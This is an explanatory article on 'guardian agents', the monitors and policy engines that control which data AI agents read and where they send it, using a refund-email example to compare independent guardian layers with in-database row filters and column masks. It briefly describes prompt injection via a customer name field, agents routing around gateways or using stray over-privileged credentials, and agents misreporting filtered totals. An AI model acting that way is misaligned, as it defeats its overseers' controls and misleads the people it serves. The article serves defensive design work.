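# Guardian agents: AI systems that watch other AI agents and enforce rules on their access to data

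## What guardian agents are and where they meet the data

A guardian agent is a system that observes other AI agents and can allow, alter or block what they do, according to a policy. An agent here means a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as querying a database, opening a file or sending an email. Much office work is moving information, so companies connect agents to the places where they store it. An agent that can read a customer database and send email can leak the database. A guardian that governs data therefore has to control which records an agent may read, which parts of those records it sees, and where it may send them.

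The name "guardian agent" is recent, though the engineering ideas behind it are much older. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) credits the name to Gartner, a technology advisory firm, and much of the writing that uses it comes from Gartner, consultancies or companies with a product to sell. Few organisations depend on guardians yet. Gartner's market guide of February 2026, as the vendor Orchid Security quotes it in The Hacker News (2026), describes deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots.

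### How an agent reaches data

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps a table of 10,000 customers, 3,000 of them European, with four columns: name, region, refund total and card number. One employee is allowed to see the European rows without the card numbers. She asks her agent to summarise European refunds and email the summary to a named recipient. The table holds 40,000 values, and her permission covers 9,000 of them (3,000 rows, three columns). The task requires even fewer, because a summary of refunds doesn't need customers' names.

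Her request goes first to the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. The harness passes the request to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model plans to query the table, add up the refunds and write the email. The model then emits a tool call, a structured request to a program outside the model. The call contains a tool's name and some arguments, in this case a query tool and a line of database code. The harness, not the model, executes the call or forwards it to a tool server to execute.

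The query needs credentials, and these matter more than the wording of the request. If the developers gave the agent a service account (an account that belongs to a program) with read access to the whole table, the database checks only that account's permissions and returns whatever the query requests. A delegated identity, meaning credentials that show both the agent and the person it acts for, lets the database apply the employee's own limits. Orchid Security says in The Hacker News that agents often finish their tasks using dormant accounts and loose tokens with excessive privileges. Orchid sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but an agent that looks for any working route to a result will use a forgotten token if it finds one.

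The database returns rows, and the harness writes them into the model's context, the text that the model processes at its next step. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns access rules from recorded agent runs. It collects only the events around model calls, because tool inputs usually pass through those events and tool outputs appear in the calls that follow. The data layer consists of the databases, warehouses, file stores and search indexes that agents read and write, along with their access controls. It can no longer control the rows once they are in the context, because the values are now ordinary text that the model can copy, shorten or add up.

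A later action may then carry them elsewhere. In the refund task that action is the email, but it can be less obvious. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine that keeps track of earlier events. In one of its examples, an agent copies a list of servers into a file called report.txt. A policy that permits uploads of the report file would let the list out. Another policy forbids uploading a copy of the list unless the agent has since rewritten it, which requires a record of where the file's contents came from.

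Some actions happen without a tool call. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a harness can start programs on its own machine and that an agent's code can open network connections directly. Either route can bypass a gateway, a server between agents and their tools that inspects the traffic passing through it.

### What can go wrong with the refund summary

Four faults are worth keeping apart, because a check that catches one of them may have no bearing on the next.

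- The agent reads too many rows. It runs under the service account, asks for the whole table and does the filtering itself. The summary may come out correct and the email may contain nothing improper, yet 7,000 rows that the employee may not see have passed through the model's context, and perhaps into the harness's logs as well.
- The agent exposes card numbers. A query for every column of the European rows respects the regional limit and still returns 3,000 card numbers. Whether any of them reach the email then depends on how the model writes it.
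- The email goes to the wrong recipient. The model may pick the wrong entry from an address book. Or an attacker may have planted an instruction in data that the agent reads, say in a customer's name field, and the model follows it (a prompt injection). The employee may read the data and may send email; the harm lies in sending this content to this address.
- The agent uses stale data. It reads last week's copy of the table from a search index and reports refunds that the company has since reversed. No access rule stands in the way, because nobody has seen anything forbidden. Permissions go stale too. If the employee changed departments on Monday, a copy of last week's access list still lets her agent in.

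Checking the query and its credentials can catch the first two. Catching the third requires the address and some knowledge of where the email's contents came from. Catching the fourth requires a date on the copy, which ordinary access rules would not normally check.

A blunt rule can block legitimate work along with the fault it is meant to prevent. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, gives the example of a data-analyst agent that may read a database but may not make external network calls. That rule prevents the agent from sending a refund summary to a stranger, but also from sending it to the named recipient if that person works outside the company.

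### What counts as a guardian

Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions. It described them as building on existing practices such as security monitoring, data filtering and log review. Gartner (2025) gave a fuller definition that June, describing guardian agents as "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI", ranging from assistants that help people review content to autonomous agents that redirect or block other agents' actions. It named three uses. Reviewers check AI-generated output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors observe and track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions automatically during operation.

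On the refund task, a reviewer would read the draft email and might notice a wrong total. A monitor would record that the agent fetched 10,000 rows when the task concerned 3,000. A protector would narrow the query before it ran, or hold the email. Only the protector plainly fits the definition of a system that can allow, alter or block. A reviewer fits it if the email waits for the review, but a monitor doesn't if someone reads its findings the next morning. Gartner seems to see the difference as one of maturity. Its undated guide, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, lays out three phases (quality control, observation and protection) and puts protection last. The consultancy Deloitte adopted the three uses for a trial in lending operations. Its *Taking a first step* lists payoff data, email summaries and generated responses among the outputs that guardians supervised there. Supervising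 those outputs is closer to quality control than to limiting what an agent may read.

This also distinguishes a guardian from a log or a dashboard. *AI agent security*, a page by the vendor Arcjet, uses the example of a function that issues refunds to argue that software that reads the traces after the function has returned provides observability, not control. Orchid Security similarly finds that many stand-alone oversight platforms lean towards observation more than intervention. Timing matters more for data than for most other actions, because a company can recover a mistaken payment but cannot undo the disclosure of 3,000 card numbers. Logs are still useful, since a monitor that notices one bad query and revokes the agent's credentials can prevent the next query, though not the first.

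Sources disagree on whether a guardian must be an AI system. Gartner's undated guide calls guardians "AI designed to monitor other AI". Deloitte calls them autonomous AI systems and argues that static rules cannot keep up with complex agents. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) defines guardian agents as separate language models that monitor worker agents. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the guardian is a language model that receives each new message along with the agent's whole message history. It returns a suspicion score, which the framework compares with a threshold.

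By contrast, Roval AI's *Guardian agents*, a vendor's blog post, describes a guardian as "typically a deterministic policy engine, not an LLM". (A deterministic engine always gives the same answer for the same input.) Under Gartner's wording, according to AI Era's *Guardian Agent*, an unofficial wiki entry, a fixed policy engine doing exactly the same supervisory work would not count as a guardian agent. But Gartner's 2025 announcement describes guardians as using deterministic evaluations as well as AI.

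In several systems, it is hard to say whether the guardian is an AI system or a set of rules that software helped to write. AgentGuardian observes agents during a period of valid use, generates an access policy for each tool from the traces, and enforces those policies at run time. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, describes GuardAgent as converting a request for a safeguard into executable code that applies the constraint.

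A guardian is best defined by what it does, whether it uses a language model or fixed rules, because evidence should settle which works better. Under this definition, a language model that decides whether another agent's action complies with a policy is one type of guardian, called a model judge. Testing either type of guardian requires measuring both its detection rate, which is the share of violations it catches, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of permitted actions it wrongly flags. A guardian could catch every violation by blocking every action, or avoid all false alarms by blocking none, so neither figure is enough alone.

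### The older ideas underneath

The idea that AI systems might need other AI systems to oversee them is eight years older than Gartner's term. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) called for research on "AI Guardians" because AI systems keep learning after release and may drift from their guidelines, reach decisions in ways people cannot see, and act with growing autonomy. Their types of guardian include an auditor, a monitor and an enforcer, which makes the article a fair precursor to Gartner's scheme. However, its examples are self-driving cars, drones and hospital software, and it does not discuss which records a system may read. They also thought that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it oversees, and compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects and quite reliable. This comparison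 fits poorly with the idea that only AI can do the job.

To control access to data, security engineers separate deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. The decision point determines whether a policy permits the request, and the enforcement point passes, changes or stops it accordingly. *AgentGuard* (2026) presents an access-control framework that applies this division to tool-using agents. A central control server receives events from agents, evaluates them against the active policies and returns decisions. Adapters between each agent's framework and its tools enforce these decisions. One server can therefore govern many agents on different machines, and the security logic stays out of the agents' planning.

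Because the decision point is separate from the enforcement point, it has only the facts it receives. An AgentGuard policy can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments of the call, the target address and the history of the session. It can therefore block the wrong recipient, but it would let through a stale copy of the refund table unless someone had recorded the copy's age as an attribute of the tool. The two terms also help distinguish different systems that are called guardians. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) uses "asset guardian" for a gate in front of a protected asset that acts only as a separate policy object specifies. That guardian is purely an enforcement point, while ORBIT's is mostly a decision point.

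The strictest account of what such a control must satisfy is in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried chiefly about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run his own programs. It concluded that the main requirement was to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user had authority to reach. An agent is a program that runs on someone's behalf, so nearly the same requirement applies to the refund task. The agent should be able to reach the employee's 9,000 values and none of the other 31,000.

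To do this, the panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised ones. Anderson set three requirements for any working version: the system must always invoke it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse and test with assurance that the checks are complete. The report then showed how a real system, the HIS 635 computer, failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check lapsed whenever most of the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. The system also failed the tamper-proof requirement, as several attempts to break in had already succeeded.

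Each demand still applies when the program is an agent. Meeting the "always invoked" demand depends on coverage, the share of an agent's actions that pass through an enforcement point. Toyoda and colleagues note that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes one way to close the gap for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In this design, every interface that can change the infrastructure rejects credentials other than the broker's, so an agent that bypasses the broker has no working credentials. The demand for tamper-proofing rules out a guardian whose rules are stored in a file that the agent can edit.

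A language model cannot meet Anderson's requirement for a small, testable mechanism, because nobody can test a large model's behaviour exhaustively. A guardian that is an AI system therefore cannot be a reference monitor in his sense. A partial solution is to let the model advise while a small fixed component acts. Arcjet takes this approach, treating a security agent as advisory unless it connects to a deterministic gate. This makes the gate dependable but does not make the model's advice more reliable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead describes a system, FORGE, that keeps the model out of the policy engine. FORGE expresses its policies in a logic-programming language and places a reference monitor where the agent invokes its tools.

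The panel behind Anderson's report also thought a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of its day, provided that the system checked every reference to the database and users could only run queries, not write programs. Hidden flaws in the software would remain a risk. An agent whose only tools are a query function and an email function resembles that system. Adding a command line would let the agent write and run programs, making it the kind of user the panel feared.

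The reference monitor has two limits. It assumes that the system has correctly identified every user at all times, which is a strong assumption when a service account hides the person behind the agent. And checking each access against a fixed list of permissions cannot settle questions that depend on earlier steps, such as whether an email is acceptable given what the agent has already read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither prompts nor access restrictions can enforce a policy that depends on earlier steps. Such a policy needs a data-flow rule, which depends on where data came from and where it is going. One of the paper's policies assigns a risk score to each proposed step. If the step sends data outside, the score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched so far, divided by the top of the scale; otherwise it is zero. For example, if refund totals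 are level 2 of 5 and card numbers are level 5 (the levels are invented), the same email scores 0.4 when the agent has queried only the totals and 1 when its query also returned the card numbers.

There is less agreement about where such rules should take effect and what should apply them. Gartner and some vendors want an independent guardian layer, owned by the company, that supervises agents across every cloud and platform they use. Others would put the rules in the data platform, where row filters remove records and column masks hide fields depending on who is asking, so forbidden values never reach the agent. A third group, mostly academics, favours fixed rules on tool calls and data flows, often written in purpose-built languages such as AgentSpec, because people can read and test such rules. Still others prefer a language model as the judge. They argue that no list of rules will cover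 everything an agent might do, and that some questions, such as whether a particular recipient should have a particular summary, depend on context that only a model can weigh at an agent's speed.

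## The case for an independent guardian across all platforms

Suppose the employee's agent in the refund task runs on one company's agent platform, the customer table sits in a second company's data warehouse, and a third company's mail service delivers the email. The warehouse can check whose credentials came with the query, but it has no record of where the totals go. The mail service receives a short message containing figures, with nothing to show that they came from customer records. The agent platform handles both steps, but only for agents that run on it. If a colleague builds a similar agent on another platform, someone has to rewrite the rules in that platform's format.

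Avivah Litan, Daryl Plummer and other Gartner analysts argue that a company needs its own guardian layer, independent of its platform suppliers, according to an unofficial summary of the firm's February 2026 market guide, AI Era's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*. According to the summary, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks are all building guardians into their own platforms, but a policy can apply on another supplier's platform only if that supplier opts in, through a partnership or a software kit. Otherwise, nothing governs what agents do between the two clouds. An independent layer would apply one policy across clouds, recognise every agent regardless of who built or registered it, and protect information on every platform.

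Specialist vendors, who stand to benefit, also support independent guardians. TechIntelPro's *NeuralTrust Named in Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) presents NeuralTrust's listing as evidence that independent oversight is needed at run time. AgilePoint, another vendor in the guide, advertises that no large cloud provider offers a complete guardian. Gartner limits the guide's circulation. Most public accounts of it come from vendors like these or from the AI Era wiki, and the accounts do not always match.

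Gartner's other argument, which Litan made in its 2025 announcement, is that people cannot keep up with the errors and attacks that arise when many agents communicate with each other. *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* (Quickenden, 2026) cites a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. If each agent made 20 tool calls a day (an invented figure), there would be 3 million calls a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers. Even if Gartner's forecast is ten times too high, it would need about 100.

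These two arguments don't fully support Gartner's conclusion. The speed argument shows that a machine must do most of the checking, but that machine need not be an agent. A row filter in a data warehouse, for example, also works at machine speed. The border argument shows that some component needs information from more than one platform, but not that this component must be an AI system.

"Independent" can also mean independent of the model or of the platform supplier. Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president, argues that a model should not be its own security authority and that the controls on it must sit where it cannot bypass or alter them, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*. Gartner also wants independence from the platform supplier, which Microsoft cannot offer on its own platform. But the boundaries between platforms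 are less fixed than the market guide suggests. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a product called Guardian Agents, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that the company is extending its discovery tools to 60 types of local agent, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. However, discovering a rival's agent is far short of controlling which records it reads.

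An independent guardian also has limited reach. Because it is separate from the platforms, it can block an action only where a platform provides a hook or where the company forces traffic through it. Orchid Security, writing in The Hacker News, reports that Gartner acknowledges integration across agent platforms remains difficult because standard interfaces are lacking. Modules inside a platform can act quickly but usually govern only that platform, while gateways can serve several platforms if teams don't route around them.

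*What are guardian agents?* (2026), by the data-quality vendor Bigeye, argues that a guardian limited to one platform may be harder to manage than no guardian at all, because a company that uses one may assume it has protection where it has none. Yet according to Bigeye's product page, *AI Guardian*, its own guardian works at launch with only two agent products, Snowflake Intelligence and Claude Code. Bigeye plans to add Databricks Genie, Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and others over the following three quarters. That is a reasonable pace for a new product, but until then a customer who runs agents on all five has the partial coverage that Bigeye warns about. A vendor's independence from the platforms gives it a reason to cover all of them, but does not ensure that it can.

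### What the market guide requires

To count as a guardian agent, a product must cover all three mandatory areas in Gartner's guide. Orchid counts nine detailed features across these areas, while AI Era lists eight.

Visibility and traceability come first. The company needs a catalogue of its agents, including unregistered ones, that lists each agent's identity, abilities and credentials. It also needs a map of how agents connect to people, systems, tools and one another, a record of who owns each agent, and tamper-evident logs. For the refund task, the company would then know that the agent exists, that the employee is responsible for it, and that it can reach both the customer table and the mail service. It might also discover the colleague's unregistered copy.

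Continuous assurance means checking an agent's condition between tasks as well as during them. Suppose a developer fixes an error by replacing the employee's delegated identity with a service account. The agent's behaviour may not change for days, but it can now access 40,000 values instead of 9,000. A guardian that regularly compares each agent's configuration with policy could flag the change before the next query. AI Era also includes compliance reports and simulated attacks on agents in continuous assurance.

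During run-time inspection and enforcement, the guardian compares what the agent is doing with its intended purpose, looks for unusual behaviour, and takes in new information about threats as it arrives. If the refund agent normally fetches 3,000 rows and requests 10,000, the guardian could block the query, revoke the agent's privileges or quarantine it. Gartner reserves automatic blocking for high-confidence cases, and unusual behaviour can be legitimate. If the employee has moved to a job that covers every region, for example, a guardian that relies on past behaviour will raise a false alarm on her first day.

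Gartner also divides guardians into sentinels, which supply context, and operatives, which act on it. In the refund task, a sentinel might record that one column holds card numbers, that the agent works for a particular employee, and that the search index is four days old. When the agent submits its query, an operative uses those facts to allow, narrow or stop it. This doesn't match the older division between decision points and enforcement points, because an operative seems to do both jobs. A weakness of this arrangement is that if a sentinel has mislabelled the card numbers as "customer reference", the operative will let them through, however good its reasoning.

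Gartner (2026) gives more cautious advice than the guide's requirements suggest. At the firm's security conference that June, the analyst Meghan Hollis recommended starting with sentinels that watch and raise alerts, then slowly adding agents that take action, with people auditing them throughout. She counted an AI tool that only monitors other agents' compliance as a guardian agent, but AI Era's account of the market guide, published four months earlier, excludes products that only monitor. A company that followed Hollis's advice would therefore start with tools that would not qualify as guardians under the guide.

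Her call for human review is compatible with the speed argument only if people review alerts, samples and the guardian's own decisions rather than every action, which would again require the 1,000 reviewers.

### Data labels, lineage and freshness

Gartner's guide, as quoted by the vendor Polygraf AI, forecasts that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from internal breaches of policy, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than from attacks. The public accounts of the guide give no basis for the 80%. It is plausible that most breaches will be internal, since an agent can retrieve too much data without an attacker's involvement. If so, a guardian that looks mainly for malicious instructions will miss most unauthorised transactions, and one that can identify the data being handled should catch more.

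Two vendors that moved into guardians from data management make this pitch. Cyera sells software that finds and labels sensitive data, and Bigeye sells software that checks whether data is complete, current and correct. The product descriptions that follow are their own.

Cyera argues that filters on prompts and outputs cannot distinguish an agent reading a meeting agenda from one reading patient records. Its Agent Guardian identifies the sensitivity, owner and lineage (the record of where data came from) of the data an agent reaches, and uses them to allow a tool call, redact part of it or block it. A product screenshot shows that it has blocked an attempt to send a report containing customer identifiers outside the company through a personal Gmail account. The decision depended on both the report's contents and its destination, as a decision about the refund email must.

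Cyera also claims that people use only about 4% of the data they can access over their working lives, while an agent will use everything it can reach as soon as a task calls for it. The company cites no source for the 4% figure, but excess permissions that did little harm while unused could matter more once an agent uses them.

Cyera gives only one accuracy figure, a claim of "98%+ precision" in classifying data. Precision is the share of items labelled sensitive that are sensitive, so it does not count the sensitive items that the classifier missed. If a classifier labelled 4,900 of the 10,000 card numbers in the customer table as sensitive, along with 100 harmless values, it would have 98% precision but miss 5,100 card numbers. Cyera does not report the share of sensitive items that its classifier misses. It also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the guardian's decisions,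 although it promises to avoid the false alarms that lead teams to switch enforcement off.

Bigeye's guardian addresses poor data quality, which access rules do not cover. It can warn, restrict, request a review, route an agent to another source, or block it. Those choices can depend on the data's quality and ownership as well as its sensitivity. Some of its example rules are ordinary security rules, such as letting agents query a dataset but not export it. The more distinctive ones concern whether the data is fit to use.

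The refund task shows how an agent can obey every access rule and still report the wrong total. On Friday, the company copies its customer table into a search index, and the European refunds in that copy come to €120,000. On Monday, the finance team reverses €15,000 of those refunds, which lowers the live total to €105,000. On Tuesday, the agent uses the employee's delegated identity to answer her request from the index. The index applies her limits, so it returns only European rows and leaves out the card numbers, and the email goes to the right person. The total in the email is 14% too high because the index still holds Friday's data.

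A freshness rule could prevent this. If policy says that refund totals must come from data less than a day old, the guardian can check when the index was last updated and reject the query if the data is too old. With lineage, the guardian can do better than reject the query, because it can identify the live table as the index's source and send the agent there. Lineage also helps when the fault is further upstream. If the feed from the payment processor failed on Sunday, the live table is wrong too, and an agent sent there would still get a wrong total.

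Quality checks can catch errors that a freshness rule misses. Suppose the company refreshes the index on Tuesday morning, but the job stops after loading 2,400 of the 3,000 European rows. The copy is only a few hours old, so it passes the freshness rule, but its total leaves out a fifth of the customers. To detect the gap, a guardian would need to know how many rows to expect.

None of these checks establishes that the answer is right. The age of a copy is only a rough guide to its accuracy. Blocking the query would have been a false alarm if the finance team had changed nothing since Friday, and the freshness rule would let the wrong total through if the team reversed a refund ten minutes after the latest copy. Someone also has to choose the age limit for each use, since a week may be fine for a staff directory but far too long for refunds. Comparing two dates requires no AI, and the data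 platform often holds the dates already, so it could apply the rule itself if it knew what the agent wanted the data for.

Neither vendor cites an independent test of its guardian. Bigeye advertises its listing as a representative vendor in Gartner's market guide under the heading "Recognized by Gartner". But a market guide "does not rate or position vendors", according to Gartner's own description, which Orchid quotes. The listing shows that Gartner considers the product relevant to the market, but it isn't evidence that the product works. The mechanism behind both products is sound, and the refund example needs something like it, but it is unknown how often they catch a stale table or an unlabelled card number in practice.

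### What the forecasts rest on

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that guardian technologies would account for at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. By February 2026, according to AI Era, the prediction had fallen to at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year. AI Era is the only public source for the 6%, though AgilePoint repeats the $3 billion. AI Era reports that Gartner took its market size from another research firm, MarketsandMarkets, which expects the market for AI agents to reach $52.62 billion by 2030. Six percent of that is $3.16 billion, which is consistent with the $3 billion figure, while 10 to 15% would be $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion.

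Gartner seems to have lowered the minimum in its forecast by 40% in eight months. It may instead have changed what it counts as a guardian or as the agentic market, and the public accounts include no explanation. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because both say "at least" and a 12% share would satisfy both, but anyone planning a budget would read them differently.

The 2025 announcement gives no method. It includes a poll of 147 chief information officers and technology leaders from a webinar on 19 May 2025, in which 24% had deployed a few agents and another 4% more than a dozen. Gartner held a webinar on the same date titled *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI*, and its description calls guardians a necessity, so the audience was probably more interested in agents than most. The market guide draws on a larger Gartner survey of 2,501 people from May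 and June 2025, in which only 17% had deployed agents and 42% planned to within a year. The published figures from both cover the use of agents and give little indication of how much companies will spend on supervising them.

Gartner estimates that companies spend under 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardians today and will spend 5 to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew. If the share is about 6% in 2030, it will have grown very fast until 2028 and then levelled off. AgilePoint tells customers that the guardian market will grow 46% a year, but AI Era gives almost the same rate, 46.3%, for the whole AI agent market. AI Era's version makes more sense, because guardians' share would stay below 1% if they grew only as fast as the whole market. For that share to reach 6% by 2030, spending on guardians would have to more than double every year.

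Gartner's boldest forecast is that by 2029, independent guardians will let more than 70% of organisations do without about half of the systems that now protect agents' activities. None of the public accounts gives the method behind this forecast either. AI Era doubts it and lists three similar earlier forecasts that it says Gartner got wrong, but it cites no source for them.

Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera, both in 2025, and Litan told IT Brew that large security companies are buying vendors that are moving into guardian agents. These acquisitions suggest demand. But if incumbents own the guardians, customers may just get a new module from their existing suppliers, and the guardians may become less independent. A forecast of displacement would then be hard to check, because nobody has defined when a renamed or merged product counts as displaced.

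### Too vague or too narrow

Gartner named the category, set its entry requirements and forecast its growth, and it sells research to the companies deciding whether to buy these products. Critics therefore call "guardian agent" an analyst's market label more than a technical idea. The personal blog post *Gartner's Guardian Agent Market Guide and the Competence Assumption Problem* (2026) points out that once Gartner defines a market, vendors plan products to fit its terms and purchasing teams organise budgets around them. AI Era accepts the term for purchasing but prefers "oversight layer" for design. It objects that "agent" names both the supervisor and the supervised, and that the term suggests a single actor when real systems have many cooperating parts.

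The border problem remains despite this criticism, because the refund task crosses three suppliers whatever the solution is called. But the criticism does weaken the forecasts, because the category can reach 6% of the market without much new data protection if vendors rename their existing monitoring and access-control products as guardians.

Gartner's use of the term has also shifted. Its undated guide, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, describes a bank's guardian that finds a customer the best loan and a parent's guardian that checks that a teenage driver has arrived safely. Neither supervises an AI system. By June 2026, Hollis was reserving the term for AI tools that supervise other AI agents and calling everything else a security agent, an assistant or possibly just a tool. Then, at the end of October, Gartner ranked vendors in a neighbouring category, AI agent management platforms.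 Quickenden quotes its definition of these as central platforms that manage agents "independent of the execution environment" and combine security, governance and cost controls. That is close to the independent layer in the market guide, but Gartner named Microsoft, a platform supplier, among the leaders. AI Era lists Microsoft's Agent 365 both among the guide's guardian products and as an example of a management platform.

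Peter Garraghan, a Lancaster University professor who founded Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, makes the opposite complaint that the current definition is "too narrow" (Mindgard, 2026). He wants guardians to repair the weaknesses that testers find as well as stop harmful actions. Mindgard announced this view alongside a product that sends its test findings, including proposed code changes and new guardrail rules, to customers' guardians, so a broader definition would help it sell that product.

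If a tester discovers that an instruction hidden in a customer's name field can redirect the refund email, fixing the agent is better than blocking the same attack every week. Mindgard's guardians would make such repairs using their access to source code, guardrail settings and cloud infrastructure. But a guardian with that much access could do far more damage than the refund agent if someone hijacked it or if it made a bad repair. Stopping the email requires only the power to hold a message.

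## The case for enforcing policy inside the data platform

An independent guardian can stop a query only if the query passes through it, but an agent can't get a row from a customer table unless the database that holds the table returns it. Companies that sell databases, or software for managing access to them, therefore argue that the database should enforce the limits on access. If it returns only what an employee may see, it doesn't matter how the employee's agent words a query or who has tricked the agent into sending it.

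Carroll (2020) argues in *The authorization layer for humans and agents on Databricks* that an attacker may use prompt injection to make an agent request any data, but the injection can't change what a fixed policy allows the agent to access. Matt Carroll runs Immuta, which sells software for managing such policies, and he updated the page in July 2026. Krishnaprasad claims in *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* that agents in Salesforce's products also retrieve only what the access rules permit, however they build their requests.

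A column mask hides the card numbers inside the engine, the part of the database that runs queries, so a query for them should return blanks however the agent writes it. A gateway that inspects the text of queries has to recognise every way of asking for the numbers. The agent can name the column, request every column with an asterisk, fetch the first eight digits and then the last eight, or query a view that presents the column under another name.

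Oracle (2026), in a technical brief on its Deep Data Security product, criticises putting access rules in application code or in an external authorisation service. Rules in application code fail when an agent writes its own SQL (the standard language for database queries), because those queries never run through that code. Developers could restrict the agent to a fixed set of functions, but then it couldn't answer questions they hadn't foreseen. An external service works only if every application calls it before every operation and enforces its decision, and checking a large table row by row in this way can be slow. The brief is sales material and reports no tests, but its criticism of rules in application code is hard to dispute.

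A database with such rules comes close to Anderson's reference monitor. Every query goes through the engine, and an agent that can only submit queries cannot edit the rules. The database does not meet Anderson's requirement for a small mechanism, because a modern database engine is far larger than the operating system that his panel thought too big to verify. But its behaviour is repeatable. An administrator can run a thousand tricky queries under the employee's identity, check that none returns a card number, and expect the same results tomorrow if nobody has changed the rules or the data.

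### One query, step by step

Suppose the refund agent sends the laziest possible query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers;
```

If the agent uses a service account that can read the whole table, it receives 10,000 rows with card numbers. The steps below combine features that Oracle and Immuta describe separately, and all the code is illustrative, not any vendor's exact syntax.

The employee's identity has to reach the database. When she signs in, her company's identity system issues a token, a signed digital statement of who she is. In Oracle's design, the token also contains her roles and attributes such as her location, and the database driver sends it with every query. The database validates the token and stores the verified facts in a security context, which it uses to apply the rules. Only trusted code may change the application's own entries in that context, because an injected instruction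 could otherwise make the agent falsely record the employee's region as the whole world.

The agent then needs permission to open the table. Carroll (2026), in *How Immuta Enables Governed Data Access for Claude*, explains that Immuta creates a temporary role, a named set of database permissions that exists only for one task:

```sql
CREATE ROLE task_7391;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO task_7391;
```

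This role opens the table, but a row filter and a column mask determine what the agent finds inside:

```
ON customers
  SHOW ROWS WHERE region = user.region
  MASK card_number
```

Before running the query, the engine rewrites it to apply these rules. The agent still sends its lazy request, but the database runs something like this:

```sql
SELECT name, region, refund_total, NULL AS card_number
FROM customers
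WHERE region = 'Europe';
```

| | Service account | Employee's identity, with filter and mask |
|---|---|---|
| Rows returned | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Readable card numbers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Readable values in total | 40,000 | 9,000 |

The database logs the query, the person who asked, the agent that acted and the rules that applied. Immuta calls this a dual-identity audit. Carroll points out that if the agent had logged in as the employee, the log would look as if she had run the query herself. Immuta deletes the role when the task ends, so agent credentials stolen later give no access.

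Deleting the role limits how long an attacker can use it, but an injected instruction usually arrives during a task, when the role still works. The filter and mask protect the data then, though the agent can still misuse whatever they let through.

Immuta's accounts differ on how narrow the temporary role is. In April, Carroll wrote that it contains only the permissions relevant to the task. By June, *Governed Data Access for the Agentic Era* (Carroll, 2026) was describing a role scoped to what the user may see. A role scoped to the user returns 9,000 readable values. A role scoped to the task could leave out customers' names and return 6,000, but something would first have to work out that a refund summary doesn't need names. Carroll also gives no figure for how long it takes to create and delete a role, which would matter to a company whose agents start thousands of tasks an hour.

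The rewriting can mislead the agent, a drawback that the vendors mention only in passing. The agent asked for all customers and received 3,000 rows, with no error message. If the employee had asked for worldwide refunds, her agent could have added up the European ones and labelled the result "worldwide". Similarly, an agent that finds 3,000 blank card numbers in a masked column may report that no European customer has a card on file. Oracle provides functions that distinguish hidden values from missing ones, but they help only if the agent uses them.

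### Oracle, Immuta, Snowflake and Databricks

Oracle builds its rules into one database product, which lets the rules control access to individual cells as well as rows and columns. Oracle's example is a manager who may update the salaries of the people who report to him but not his own. The database denies access unless a policy grants it. Companies can exempt older applications and apply the rules only to agents at first, which makes the product easier to adopt. However, an agent that obtained an exempt application's credentials would escape the rules.

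Immuta writes policies in one place and installs them in other companies' platforms, including Databricks and Snowflake, as those platforms' own filters, masks and permissions. It stores no data and doesn't sit between the agent and the database, and Carroll says enforcement continues even if Immuta is disconnected. He argues that this layer is worth paying for because it scales. Suppose access depends on a person's region (five of them), department (four) and clearance to see card numbers (yes or no). A company that makes a separate role for each combination needs 40 roles, and a sixth region adds eight more. If the company instead uses one rule that compares the user's region with the row's region, it doesn't have to change the rule when it adds a region.

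Immuta attaches such rules to tags, so one policy that masks anything tagged as a card number can cover thousands of tables. But, as with Gartner's sentinels, the rule fails if the label is missing. A system that grants access column by column would hide a new, untagged column until someone allowed access to it, but it would also give administrators more work.

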